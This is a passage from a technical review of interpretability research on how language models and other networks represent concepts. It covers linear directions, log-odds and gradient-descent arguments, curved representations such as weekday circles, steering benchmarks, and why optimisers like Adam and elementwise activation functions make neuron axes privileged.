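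Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the chosen inner product, but this is weaker evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a forum post, argues that such right angles appear practically everywhere, even where they should not. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even random directions are usually nearly perpendicular. The objection applies less to the tests on left-out word pairs, which included a comparison with random pairs.

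The definitions also suit some concepts better than others. Truthfulness has no natural word pair, and one pair can correspond to several concepts, according to *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025). A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge has no obvious opposite, an example given in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Park and others later extended the theory to concepts without opposites, such as whether a text is about an animal, in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*.

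### What the training objective contributes

Park and colleagues showed what follows if word pairs share a direction, but not why training should produce one. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) addresses this question with a simplified model of language. The model has *m* yes-or-no concepts, which may depend on one another, and each word stands for one combination of their values, so three concepts give eight possible words. A context settles some of the concepts and leaves the rest open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal, but not its gender. The probability of the next word is the probability of its values for the open concepts, given the settled ones.

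The network that learns this language is a table with one vector for every word and one for every combination of settled and open concepts. It has no hidden layers, and a softmax turns the vectors into predictions.

The usual training objective, cross-entropy, is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Suppose that gender is independent of all other concepts and that three quarters of words are male. Whenever a context leaves gender open, the correct log-odds of "queen" against "king" are log(1/3), or about −1.1, and the same goes for "woman" against "man". If the network has learned these odds, then for every such context

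λ(*x*)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = λ(*x*)·(γ(woman) − γ(man)) = −1.1.

Subtracting one side from the other shows that the two word differences are equal within the space that these context vectors span, and can differ only in directions perpendicular to all of them. This is the log-odds theorem of Jiang and colleagues. Similar arguments appeared earlier in research on word embeddings, an older way of representing words as vectors.

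The theorem covers only contexts that leave the concept open, so it does not determine how word pairs respond to "he" and "she". If male and female words are equally common, −1.1 becomes 0 and the theorem gives no direction. It also requires the network to learn the right odds between words that the context rules out, such as "man" and "woman" after a phrase about royalty, although training does little to enforce them. Finally, a concept that depends directly on *k* others may not have a single direction. Jiang and colleagues proved that its word differences then occupy at most 2^*k* dimensions (eight if *k* is 3), again after setting aside the directions that the argument cannot control.

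### What gradient descent contributes

A different argument applies when the context determines a concept's value. In the simplified language, a context that determines that the gender is female gives "king" a probability of exactly zero. A softmax cannot produce zero, so training keeps pushing the log-odds further apart indefinitely.

Let *v* be the difference γ(queen) − γ(king), and let *u*₁ and *u*₀ be the vectors for a female and a male context. Jiang and colleagues isolate the part of training that separates the two words and give it the loss

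exp(−*v*·*u*₁) + exp(*v*·*u*₀),

added up over all word pairs that differ in gender. The loss approaches zero as *v*·*u*₁ grows and *v*·*u*₀ falls, and many directions of *v* achieve this. Which one the network ends up with depends on gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts the parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss fastest. For a loss of this kind with fixed context vectors, gradient descent is known to approach the direction that separates the two contexts by the widest margin. Every word pair that differs in gender faces the same two context vectors, so all the pairs approach the same direction. A training procedure's tendency to favour one solution among many equally good ones is called its implicit bias. Here it produces parallel differences regardless of how common the concept is or what it correlates with.

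In practice, the context vectors are trained too. The simplest case has a single loss, exp(−*u*·*v*), and training updates both vectors. Each step adds a small multiple of *v* to *u* and the same multiple of *u* to *v*. The sum *u* + *v* grows without limit while the difference *u* − *v* shrinks, so the two vectors end up pointing the same way. Jiang and colleagues extended this to many word pairs, assuming that all the vectors start out perpendicular and equal in length. The direction for reading a concept is then the same as the direction for steering it, which the softmax formula alone does not require.

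These proofs consider one part of training in isolation and assume it continues forever. In real text, a word's probability is rarely exactly zero, since a writer can call a woman "king". Many words also don't specify every concept. "Doctor", for example, doesn't specify gender. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this one-to-one match between words and concept settings may not hold for real language models.

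Their simulations suggest that the conclusion holds in more conditions than the proofs cover. They generated random versions of the language with three to seven concepts and trained a network with as many dimensions as concepts. They measured the cosine between differences for the same concept, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The averages were at least 0.97 among word differences, among context differences, and between the two. The concepts in these simulations depended on one another at random, so the theorem for independent concepts cannot explain the result. The pattern also held when contexts or words were missing, when there were fewer dimensions than concepts, and when Adam, another common training method, replaced stochastic gradient descent.

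The agreement was much looser in LLaMA-2. Jiang and colleagues took translated sentences from books, computed the average difference between the context vectors for two languages, and compared it with the directions from the 27 sets of word pairs. As the theory predicts, the French–Spanish context direction was closer to the word directions for pairs of languages than to those for grammatical concepts. But the cosines were well below those in the simulations, so the context and word directions are related but not identical. The researchers suggest that abstract concepts may need more than one dimension.

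Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure is a by-product of learning probabilities and does not depend on a particular architecture. The network in their simulations was only a table of vectors, so the results show that linear structure does not require a deep architecture. However, they cannot explain why probes also work in the intermediate layers of a transformer. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) instead attributes linear structure to the constraints that a network's architecture imposes.

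### Can data reveal the concepts behind them?

Another group of theorems concerns identifiability, the recovery of the true factors from data. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) assume that concepts are linear. In their model, each observation comes from a hidden vector *Z*, and a concept's value is *a*·*Z* for some direction *a*. For pictures, *a*·*Z* might be how red an object is. Their theorem gives conditions for finding these concepts, but because it assumes linearity, it does not explain why concepts are linear.

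The researchers suppose that someone has a general dataset and several filtered ones, such as a collection of pictures of dark red objects. The filter is imprecise. When it selects for the value *b*, an observation's chance of inclusion falls off along a bell curve of width σ as *a*·*Z* moves away from *b*. The logarithm of the ratio between the filtered and general distributions is then

log *p_b*(*Z*) − log *p*(*Z*) = −(*a*·*Z* − *b*)² / 2σ² + constant.

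The general distribution, however complicated, cancels out, leaving only the value of the concept. Two models that fit all the datasets must give the same ratios. Rajendran and colleagues prove that the models must then also give the same value for every concept, up to reordering, scaling and shifts.

The number of datasets needed depends on how many concepts the researcher wants, not on the size of *Z*. Recovering five concepts from a 1,000-dimensional *Z* typically takes seven datasets, whereas methods that recover all of *Z* need about 1,000. The filters must select sufficiently varied values, and no concept may appear only together with another. On artificial data with two to four concepts, a network trained to distinguish filtered data from general data reached an *R*² of at least 0.94 and a mean correlation coefficient between 0.86 and 0.98.

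Ordinary text does not come in datasets filtered for known concepts with bell-shaped noise, as the theorem requires. The theorem also requires a smooth map from *Z* to the data, but words are discrete. Rajendran and colleagues argue that the training data of large language models are diverse enough to meet the core assumptions in effect, but they did not test this. Their experiment with LLaMA compared ways of steering along a direction for truthfulness that they assumed already existed. Adding the average difference between true and false answers raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 25.7 to 28.8 per cent, while a random direction gave 25.8. Averaging helps because irrelevant differences between the answers tend to cancel. The improvement shows that the direction is useful, but not that diverse data made it recoverable.

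### Representations as log probabilities of concepts

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, use assumptions closer to real text. Their concepts are discrete, may depend on one another in any way, and need not be fully visible in the words. The concepts generate both the context and the next word, which have no other connection. If *c* is one complete setting of all the concepts, Bayes' rule gives

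log P(*y* | *x*) = log P(*y* | *c*) + log P(*c* | *x*) − log P(*c* | *x*, *y*).

Liu and colleagues average this equation over the settings that a word *y* suggests, then subtract the same expression for a reference word. The left-hand side becomes a log-odds, which the softmax equates to λ(*x*) times a difference between word vectors. With *d* independent word differences, they can solve for λ(*x*), much as two word pairs fixed both coordinates in the example with "he" and "she". If the effect of the last term is small, the solution is

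λ(*x*) ≈ *A* [log P(*c* | *x*)] + *b*.

The bracket lists the log probability of each possible setting of the concepts, given the context. The matrix *A* and the vector *b* are the same for every context. If two contexts differ in a single two-valued concept, and the concepts are nearly certain given each context, the difference between their vectors lies approximately along one direction. Reading and steering follow from the same equation.

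It is easy to find enough independent words in a large vocabulary, but harder to justify neglecting the last term. The context and the next word must together leave almost no doubt about the concepts, although Liu and colleagues themselves observe that a speaker's intent or tone may never show in the text. The words in the derivation must also suggest nearly the same concept settings. "King" and "queen" fail this condition completely if each word determines the gender. The proof could use other words, but it needs enough of them to determine all *d* coordinates.

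The matrix *A* can also lose information. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 possible settings, far more than the few thousand coordinates of a typical language model. Different lists of log probabilities can therefore produce the same vector, and some concepts may not be recoverable from it.

In simulations, a linear classifier identified the concepts more accurately when more observed variables revealed them, as the theory predicts. Liu and colleagues then tested language models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families with the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues had used. For each concept, they computed a direction from the differences between word pairs and trained a linear classifier on the same pairs. Each classifier's weights aligned with the direction for its own concept and much less with the others. This agrees with the theory but is a weak test of it, because a classifier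 that separates two groups often points roughly along the difference between their averages anyway. The experiment did not measure the concepts' log probabilities directly.

They also used the classifiers' estimated probabilities to judge sparse autoencoders trained on the final layer of three Pythia models. For each concept, they found the dictionary feature that correlated best with the estimate. All four types of autoencoder scored below 0.8 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. So a concept can have a direction that researchers can find with labelled examples but that an unsupervised dictionary only approximates.

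### Directions without neurons

These arguments apply most directly to the final layer of a language model, where the softmax acts. Park and colleagues leave the intermediate layers, where researchers often steer models, to future work. The GANs and diffusion models in the image experiments do not end in a softmax over words, so the log-odds argument does not explain why adding a fixed vector changes a face. The theorems also do not establish that every concept has one straight direction rather than a curve or a space of several dimensions.

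The training method may matter less than the gradient-descent argument implies. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them. Gradient descent can still matter when some target probabilities are zero, because softmax models can approach zero but never reach it, and different models can do so along different directions.

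According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. The theorems here count two representations as the same if an invertible linear map turns one into the other. One such map is the 45-degree rotation that mixed head angle and skin brightness. If the word vectors are rotated to match, a language model rotated this way makes the same predictions, still has shared directions and can still be steered, but its concepts no longer have their own units. The theorem of Rajendran and colleagues recovers the value of each concept separately, but even there the direction that carries the value can point anywhere in the space. If language models do tend to give a concept its own neuron, the tendency must come from something outside these theorems, such as a penalty on activity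 or an operation that treats each coordinate separately.

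## When does a concept need more than one fixed direction?

The theories of straight directions mostly concern concepts with two values, such as male and female. The day of the week has seven values and the year has many more, and the values of such a concept may lie on a curve. The direction that adds a concept to an activation may also differ from the one that detects it, and both may change from layer to layer.

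### Circles and curves

Weekdays were the first clear case. Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that language models tend to arrange the days in order around a circle, according to Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*. In an ideal version of this layout, day *k*, counting from Monday as 0, sits at

(cos(2π*k*/7), sin(2π*k*/7)).

The circle places Sunday and Monday as close together as any other neighbouring days, whereas a straight line from Monday to Sunday would place them furthest apart. Moving forward by a day is a rotation of about 51 degrees. Adding a fixed vector can't reproduce this rotation, because the step between days changes direction around the circle. The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), while the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87), which points almost the opposite way. Months on a circle would work the same way, with twelve points 30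 degrees apart.

Each day still has a direction of its own. Projecting the seven points on Monday's position gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and less for the rest, so a threshold of 0.8 detects Monday. Representing all seven days together takes two coordinates. Engels and colleagues also replaced the angle for one day with the angle for another and rebuilt the activation. This changed the model's predictions about weekdays, which shows that the circle affects the model's output.

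Years don't repeat, but their representations can still lie on a curve. If they lay in order along a straight line, every weighted sum of the coordinates would rise steadily, fall steadily or stay constant from 1950 to 2020, so none could be high for the 1980s and low for the years before and after. A curve that bends through several dimensions makes such a sum possible.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, introduced a method for finding these curves. (A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, possibly with more dimensions.) An ordinary linear probe has a fixed target, such as the year itself. Modell's Manifold Probe looks for the target and the readout together. Given activations *x_i* for works with release years *z_i*, it chooses a function *f*, weights *w* and a constant *b* to minimise

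Σ (*f*(*z_i*) − *w*·*x_i* − *b*)²,

plus penalties on large weights and on sharp bends in *f*. The function must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, since otherwise a constant would fit perfectly. The probe then looks for a second function that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Finally, a regression in the opposite direction finds the vector *u_k* by which the activation changes, on average, when *f_k* rises by 1. The estimated curve is

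φ(*z*) = *u*₁*f*₁(*z*) + *u*₂*f*₂(*z*) + …

Modell applied the probe to LLaMA-2, using the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books, half of them reserved for testing. The easiest function to read out was close to the year itself. At layer 16, rotating the first five functions so that they were nearly zero for most years turned them into rough detectors for decades. Linear readouts explained 34 to 44 per cent of the variance of these detectors in the test works, so the decades overlap considerably. For 17,381 places in the United States, many of the rotated functions picked out single states, and the best unrotated function was easier to read out than latitude or longitude.

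To test whether the model uses the curve, Modell added 100 × φ(*z*) to the activation at the end of a title and recorded which release years the model then favoured. Across 1,400 works, this moved the answers towards the target year *z* with some success. It worked best around layers 8 and 14 and had no effect from layer 20 onwards. The model still answered with a year about as often as before, except when the target was in the 1950s. The result is evidence that points on the curve have a causal effect, but it does not show that the bends are necessary, because Modell compared these runs with unsteered ones and not with steering along a straight line.

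### Writing a concept and reading it

Even a concept with a straight direction may need one direction for writing and another for reading, as with reading and steering in the softmax theory. The writing direction is the vector that the network adds to an activation when the concept is present. Projecting the activation onto the reading direction gives the amount of the concept. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) studies such pairs in image classifiers.

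Suppose that a layer with two units stores the amount of sky in a picture, *a*, and the amount of boat, *b*, as

*x* = *a*(1, 0) + *b*(1, 2) = (*a* + *b*, 2*b*).

The writing direction for sky is (1, 0). Projecting *x* onto it gives *a* + *b*, which includes the boat term *b*. Projecting onto (1, −0.5) gives *a*, because the boat terms cancel. The directions for writing and reading sky differ because the writing directions for sky and boat are not at right angles.

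If sky and boats also tend to occur together, the writing direction becomes harder to find. A standard estimate, which Doumanoglou and colleagues describe, is the covariance of the activation with the concept divided by the concept's variance. In this example it equals

cov(*x*, *a*)/var(*a*) = (1, 0) + (1, 2) × cov(*a*, *b*)/var(*a*).

If sky and boats vary independently, the last term is zero and the estimate is correct. If they have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the estimate is (1.5, 1). Adding that vector raises the amount of sky by 1 and the amount of boat by 0.5, so an experimenter might credit sky with an effect that boats helped produce. Subtracting the average activation without sky from the average with sky causes the same problem, because the pictures with sky contain more boats.

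Modell's method also relies on the year being independent of everything else about a work. If older works in the data were more often books, for example, steering towards 1955 would also push the model towards books.

Doumanoglou and colleagues use the reading direction to find where in a picture a concept appears, and the writing direction to test how the classifier's prediction changes with more or less of that concept. They need both directions to estimate, for example, how much the sky in one part of a picture contributes to a prediction.

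### The same concept at different depths

Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, followed seven concepts, including negation, causation and credibility, through the layers of 35 language models. For each concept, Henry used 250 pairs of contrasting texts, which formed two groups. At every layer, Henry measured the separation between the groups by dividing the distance between their average activations by the spread within them. This separation often has several peaks. A concept allocation zone is the run of layers around one peak, between the low points on either side. Each concept had 2.2 zones per model on average. In Pythia-1.4B, for instance, the separation for temporal order peaked at layer 4 and again at layer 12.

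Henry compared the directions at the shallow and deep peaks in 34 concept-model pairs. The average cosine for each concept was between 0.12 and 0.41 (angles of roughly 66 to 83 degrees), compared with about 0.02 for random directions. A direction from one peak is therefore usually a poor estimate of the direction at the other.

The early direction may still detect the concept in later layers, because layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it. Suppose that an early layer adds (1, 0) when a text contains a negation, and a later layer adds (0, 3). The difference between texts with and without negation is then (1, 3), whose cosine with the early direction is only 0.32. But the two groups differ by 1 along the early direction, as they did before the later layer.

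The evidence for the zones is weak. Henry published the work in May 2026 and corrected it in August. The corrected version confirms none of the seven predictions that Henry had fixed in advance. Henry predicted that shallow peaks would reflect single words and deep peaks context, but directions at both depths were almost perpendicular to the vectors of related words. Henry also withdrew the claim that a direction changes abruptly between zones, so the data may show one direction rotating gradually. In a pilot test, removing the direction at a peak had no more effect on next-word predictions than removing it at comparable layers elsewhere. A single language model wrote all the contrasting texts, which may limit how far the results apply to the concepts as people understand them.

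Concept directions in the activations also differ from those in the output embeddings, the word vectors γ(*y*) that the softmax uses. Word vectors vary a lot along some directions and little along others. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, measured how far concept vectors lie along the high-variance or low-variance directions, using the 27 concepts of Park and colleagues in 17 models. They divided the squared length of each concept vector among the principal directions of the word vectors. Their score is 0 if the squared length is spread across these directions in the same proportions as the variance, positive if more of it lies in high-variance directions, and negative if more lies in low-variance ones.

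For concept directions from the final layer's activations, the score was negative in all 17 models and averaged −0.28. A negative score alone is weak evidence, because a random vector spreads its length evenly over all directions, most of which have low variance. Random vectors scored between −0.16 and −0.28. In 13 of the 17 models, concept directions lay further towards the low-variance end than random vectors in the same model did; the exceptions were two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE. Directions from linear probes and sparse autoencoders also scored below zero, but within the range for random vectors, so they are weaker evidence.

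Differences between word vectors showed the opposite pattern. In four models, the differences for concept pairs such as "king" and "queen" averaged about +0.07, compared with about −0.10 for 1,000 random word pairs per model. One of the four, a Llama 3.2 model, had failed the comparison with random vectors, so both patterns passed their null tests in three models.

Most of the shift happens early. Across the 17 models, the average score for concept directions was −0.01 at the embedding layer, −0.17 after the first transformer layer and about −0.30 halfway through. A direction taken from word vectors may therefore describe the activations poorly even after the first transformer layer.

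Part of the contrast may come from the difference between reading a concept and steering with it. Park and colleagues turn reading directions into steering directions with an inverse covariance matrix, which divides each component by its variance. A vector with equal components along directions of variance 4 and 1 becomes (0.25, 1), with 94 per cent of its squared length in the low-variance direction. But in other tests, Acharya and colleagues used this matrix to carry concept directions from one language to another, and it did no better than a fake matrix with the same variances along random directions.

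The low-variance part of a concept vector may also be safer for steering. In four of five models, adding it disturbed predictions less than adding the high-variance part did. But Acharya and colleagues had already run the experiment when they chose which steering strengths to count, so the result needs a fresh test.

### Concepts with many values

A direction may separate sentences about animals from other sentences and still represent animals badly, for example because steering along it produces only dogs. MAxBench, a benchmark by Appapogu and colleagues, takes this into account and covers animals, countries, vehicles, plants, weekdays and years in four language models.

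Each method first estimates a shape in activation space that should contain the concept. The shape may be a line through the origin, a curve, or an affine subspace, which is a flat space of one or more dimensions shifted away from the origin:

{*Lq* + *b*}.

The columns of *L* are the directions, *q* is any list of coefficients, and the offset *b* is the average activation for the concept. The researchers draw random points from the shape and move the model's activation towards each point while the model answers an unrelated prompt. Another language model gives the answers three separate scores from 0 to 2, for mentioning the concept, for fluency and for following the prompt. A fourth score measures how many different values and categories appear. The final score is the harmonic mean of the four, so one low score lowers it sharply.

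In Gemma-3-1B, the two one-dimensional methods scored 1.04 and 0.68, while the five affine methods scored between 1.54 and 1.59. The extra dimensions explain only part of this gap. The affine methods' scores changed little between one and 16 dimensions, and fell when Appapogu and colleagues set the offset to zero. A cloud of points around the concept's average, with no chosen directions, scored 1.39. The directions mattered more in the other three models, where the cloud did much worse.

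The sampling rule may also put single directions at a disadvantage. It draws coefficients from a normal distribution centred on zero, and single directions have no offset, so about half of the sampled points lie on the opposite side of the origin from the concept. Someone steering with a single direction would normally choose the sign to avoid this.

Weekdays have a natural order, which allows a comparison with a method that fits a smooth closed curve through the average activation for each day. For each model, the table gives the better of the two one-dimensional methods and the best of the five affine methods.

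| Method | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.73 |
| Affine subspace | 1.84 | 1.81 | 1.72 |
| Closed curve | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Asking in the prompt | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

The curve did clearly better than the best flat space in one model, worse in another and about the same in the third. Even for a concept with a circular layout, a flat space that contains the circle is often good enough for steering. Asking the model to mention a weekday worked better than any intervention in two of the three models. The tests used one layer per model and five prompts, so small differences are weak evidence.

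### Many linear concepts, but not all

These results count against the idea that every concept has one fixed direction, but the linear representation hypothesis also has a weaker form. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, distinguishes the weak version, that networks represent some or many of the features they use as directions, from the strong version, that they represent all or nearly all of them this way. The essay calls the weak version well supported and the strong one speculative, since finding many directions does not show what else a network contains. For example, a network might make legal knight moves in chess through a collection of circuits and rules of thumb, without any direction that represents the rule.

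Modell argues that curves are also compatible with the weak version of the hypothesis, because the shape of a curve determines which facts about the concept a linear readout can recover. If the weekdays lie on a circle, for example, a linear readout can recover each day, although "weekday" has no single direction.

This defence is too easy to make when there are many dimensions. In six dimensions, a linear threshold can separate any one of seven points from the other six, unless all seven lie in a flat space with fewer dimensions. With thousands of dimensions, fitting a readout that identifies each weekday in its own training examples therefore proves almost nothing. To count as evidence, the readout has to work in new contexts and do better than one trained on random labels.

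The weak version claims only that many concepts are linear, so one nonlinear concept would not refute it. Stronger evidence against it would come from a broad sample of concepts that a model demonstrably uses and that nobody had selected for being linear. The claim would be doubtful if, for most of that sample, linear readouts failed in new contexts where nonlinear ones succeeded under the same controls, and if vectors that steered a concept in some contexts failed in others. The 27 concepts that Park, Acharya and their colleagues used are not such a sample, because most are analogies that researchers had compiled to study older word embeddings, where parallel differences between words were already well known.

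## What makes the axes of single neurons special?

The theories of linear representation give no reason to expect concepts to align with the coordinate axes. Yet some units in image generators activate where tables or trees appear, and some style channels control a single attribute. If this is more than chance, something in these networks or their training must make the coordinate axes different from other directions. Researchers call such axes privileged.

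### The symmetry argument

Suppose that one layer computes *h* = *Wx* and the next computes *Vh*, where *W* and *V* are matrices of weights. Let *R* be a rotation. Replacing *W* with *RW* and *V* with *VR*ᵀ rotates *h*, but the output stays the same, because *R*ᵀ undoes *R*:

(*VR*ᵀ)(*RW*)*x* = *VWx*.

The original network and the rotated one therefore have the same loss. Suppose also that the starting weights are random with no preferred direction, and that the training rule commutes with rotations, meaning that rotating the start rotates the result in the same way. Then every training run that puts "tree" along a direction *v* has an equally likely counterpart that puts it along *Rv*. Over many runs, the direction for "tree" is spread evenly over all directions.

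When directions are spread evenly through a space with many dimensions, they have almost no alignment with the axes. In 1,280 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.1 with the nearest axis, an angle of about 84 degrees.

In a forum comment, Caples points out that symmetric training with gradient descent is very unlikely to align features with the axes, but has no mechanism for removing features that already lie along them. Caples guesses that a model trained first under a rule that favours the axes and then with gradient descent would keep its privileged axes.

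Something has to break the symmetry for alignment to be more than chance. Candidates include a function that acts on each coordinate separately, a training rule that keeps separate statistics for each weight, a penalty that depends on the axes, and the noise in a variational autoencoder, which is usually independent for each coordinate.

Most of these treat all the coordinates alike, so they leave a smaller symmetry in place. Swapping two units, along with their weights, still changes nothing. Even if training reliably gives trees their own unit, that unit's number will differ between runs.

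### Comparing neuron axes with random ones

The direct way to test for privileged axes is to rotate a trained layer and look for concepts in the rotated coordinates. The rotated layer contains the same information, so if fewer of its coordinates match concepts, the original axes must have been special. *Network Dissection*, a 2017 study of image classifiers that preceded *GAN Dissection*, included such a rotation. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, counts it among several studies that found at least some tendency for single neurons to represent single concepts. Bird also cites a 2014 study by Szegedy and others that found no such tendency.

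Another test, which needs no list of concepts, compares the units of two trained networks. If the axes are arbitrary, the first network's units should match the second's no better than they match a rotated copy of the second's. Most measures of similarity between networks can't be used for this test because they are insensitive to rotation by design. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) therefore introduces a measure that matches individual neurons across networks.

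Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for privileged axes in recordings from several brain systems and in convolutional networks trained on natural images or sounds. The axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brain systems and networks trained on the corresponding sense. Training did not specify which axes the networks should use, so this agreement is good evidence that the axes are not arbitrary. It does not show that each shared axis corresponds to a concept people would name.

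*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (Srivastava, Williams and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the axes help a network do its task. Srivastava and colleagues trained 180 image classifiers with an extra loss term that either rewarded or penalised alignment between one layer's units and those of a reference network. At every layer, the networks trained towards the reference axes classified images more accurately than those trained away from them, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. Srivastava and colleagues take this as support for the idea that certain axes suit networks with nonlinear activation functions.

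A weakness of the comparison is that the alignment score depends on the layer's overall geometry as well as on its individual neurons. Training a network to lower the score may therefore also have removed useful geometry, which could explain its drop in accuracy. A cleaner experiment would hold the geometry fixed and change only the orientation of the axes.

Classifiers also have an output layer with one unit per class. This ties categories to coordinates, which gives classifiers a source of privileged axes that most generators lack. Results from classifiers may therefore overstate how strongly a generator's units differ from random directions.

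### Activation functions

Most networks apply a nonlinear activation function between one matrix of weights and the next. If *f* is this function, the rotated network computes *VR*ᵀ*f*(*RWx*), which always equals the original output *Vf*(*Wx*) only if

*f*(*Rh*) = *Rf*(*h*).

Ordinary activation functions fail this condition because they transform each coordinate separately. Bird compared one of them, the hyperbolic tangent, with a version that satisfies the condition in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025). The two functions are

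*f*_elementwise(*h*) = (tanh *h*₁, tanh *h*₂, …, tanh *h_d*)

*f*_isotropic(*h*) = tanh(‖*h*‖) *h*/‖*h*‖,

where ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*. The isotropic function shortens the vector without changing its direction, by an amount that depends only on its length.

The functions are identical along the axes, where both turn (2, 0) into (0.96, 0). Rotating (2, 0) by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 1.41), which the isotropic function turns into (0.68, 0.68), a vector of length 0.96 as before. The elementwise function turns it into (0.89, 0.89), which has length 1.26. The elementwise function therefore shortens vectors less along the diagonal than along an axis, so the layer's behaviour depends on the direction of its activations.

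Bird suggests that some regions of such a function are more useful to the network than others, so training moves activations towards them. Swapping coordinates or changing their signs leaves the form of the elementwise function unchanged, so each region has copies around the different axes. Activations can therefore gather in several equivalent places instead of all crowding into one, which would lose the differences between inputs. With the isotropic function, every angle is equally useful, so nothing draws activations towards particular angles.

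In *Spotlight Resonance*, Bird tested the idea on autoencoders, which compress an input and then rebuild it. The inputs were small pictures from two standard collections, MNIST and CIFAR. Bird chose plain gradient descent with momentum, normally distributed starting weights and no penalties, so that only the activation function favoured any direction. Bird also built activation functions whose special directions differed from the coordinate axes. In one network, a layer of 24 units had 48 special directions.

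To find where the activations gathered, Bird turned a narrow cone through the plane between two special directions, *b_i* and *b_j*, and recorded

the fraction of activations *h* for which (*h*/‖*h*‖)·*b*(θ) ≥ 0.9,

where *b*(θ) is the direction of the cone at angle θ. The threshold of 0.9 accepts activations within about 26 degrees of the cone's centre. If activations have no preference for the special directions, this fraction should not peak there. After training, it rose sharply in some planes as the cone passed a special direction, with swings of up to about 90 per cent of the data. In many other planes it stayed near zero. There were no such peaks before training.

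Bird found no alignment with the units when the special directions lay elsewhere. This is strong evidence, within these small networks, that coordinate axes matter because of the functions that act on them, not because they are coordinates. The encoder had no activation function just before the measured layer, so the function could not have aligned the activations directly. Training must have aligned them by changing the encoder's weights.

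These experiments did not include a function without special directions, but the later ones did, comparing two versions of the hyperbolic tangent. This time, Bird took activations close to a plane containing two special directions, projected them onto it and plotted their density, which preserves their lengths as well as their angles. Activations tended to form narrow clusters around the special directions with the elementwise function, and to stay spread out with the isotropic one. A comparison of variants of another activation function, leaky ReLU, also supported the link with symmetry, although individual plots varied. In preliminary results, clustering went along with larger reconstruction errors, so privileged axes may make reconstruction less accurate.

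These experiments show that an activation function can create privileged axes on its own, but not how much it contributes in a large generator, where the training rule, normalisation and the data also have an influence. A cluster along an axis is not necessarily a concept. Bird notes that alignment across a whole dataset suggests that each neuron codes for one concept, but establishing this requires separately checking groups of inputs that share a meaning. Bird found some "grandmother neurons" this way, but in small autoencoders, which have far fewer concepts to represent than a model trained on much of the internet.

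### How Adam breaks the symmetry

A training rule could have preferred axes even if the network's functions have none, but gradient descent does not. It changes the weights *w* by −η∇*L*(*w*), where ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss and η is the learning rate. Rotating the weights rotates the gradient, and therefore the step, in the same way. Maes, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, prove this for gradient descent on batches of data and note that it also holds with momentum.

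Adam, the usual training rule for language models, changes each weight by

−η*m_i* / (√*v_i* + ε),

where *m_i* is a running average of that weight's gradient, *v_i* is a running average of the gradient's square, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A weight with consistently large gradients thus has its steps scaled down, and one with small gradients has them scaled up. Squaring each coordinate does not commute with rotation.

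If two weights have gradient (3, 1), gradient descent moves them by −η(3, 1). At Adam's first step, *m_i* equals the gradient and *v_i* its square, so the step is −η(1, 1). Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees changes the gradient to (1.41, 2.83), but Adam's step is still −η(1, 1). In the original coordinates, this step is −η(1.41, 0), which moves only the first weight. Gradient descent would still give −η(3, 1).

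Maes and colleagues measured how much Adam depends on the choice of coordinates by rotating the gradients before Adam processed them and rotating its steps back. Random rotations of all the weights together slowed training by 16 per cent for a small GPT-2 model and by 96 per cent for a transformer image classifier. Rotations that mixed only the weights leading into the same neuron did not slow training. Adam therefore benefits from some, but not all, features of the usual coordinates. However, these experiments rotated weights, and a rotation that mixes weights from different layers does not correspond to any rotation of one layer's activations.

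Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, examined a case much closer to the symmetry argument. The task, matrix sensing, is to recover a hidden 40 × 40 matrix from weighted sums of its entries. There are fewer sums than entries, so infinitely many matrices fit the sums, and the question is which one training finds. Singh wrote the matrix as *UV*ᵀ, which amounts to a two-layer network with no activation function. Rotating the hidden units by *Q* changes *U* to *UQ* and *V* to *VQ* but leaves the product unchanged.

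Singh trained this model with nine optimisers (training rules), three times each. Four of them commute with rotations of the hidden units: gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo, and "scalar-Adam", which replaces the separate *v_i* with one average. The other five, including Adam, treat coordinates separately. The hidden matrix had rank 3, so three hidden units are enough to represent it. Singh measured the error as the distance from this matrix, relative to its size. The highest error in the first group was 0.313, and the lowest in the second was 0.337. Adam averaged 0.570 and scalar-Adam 0.201.

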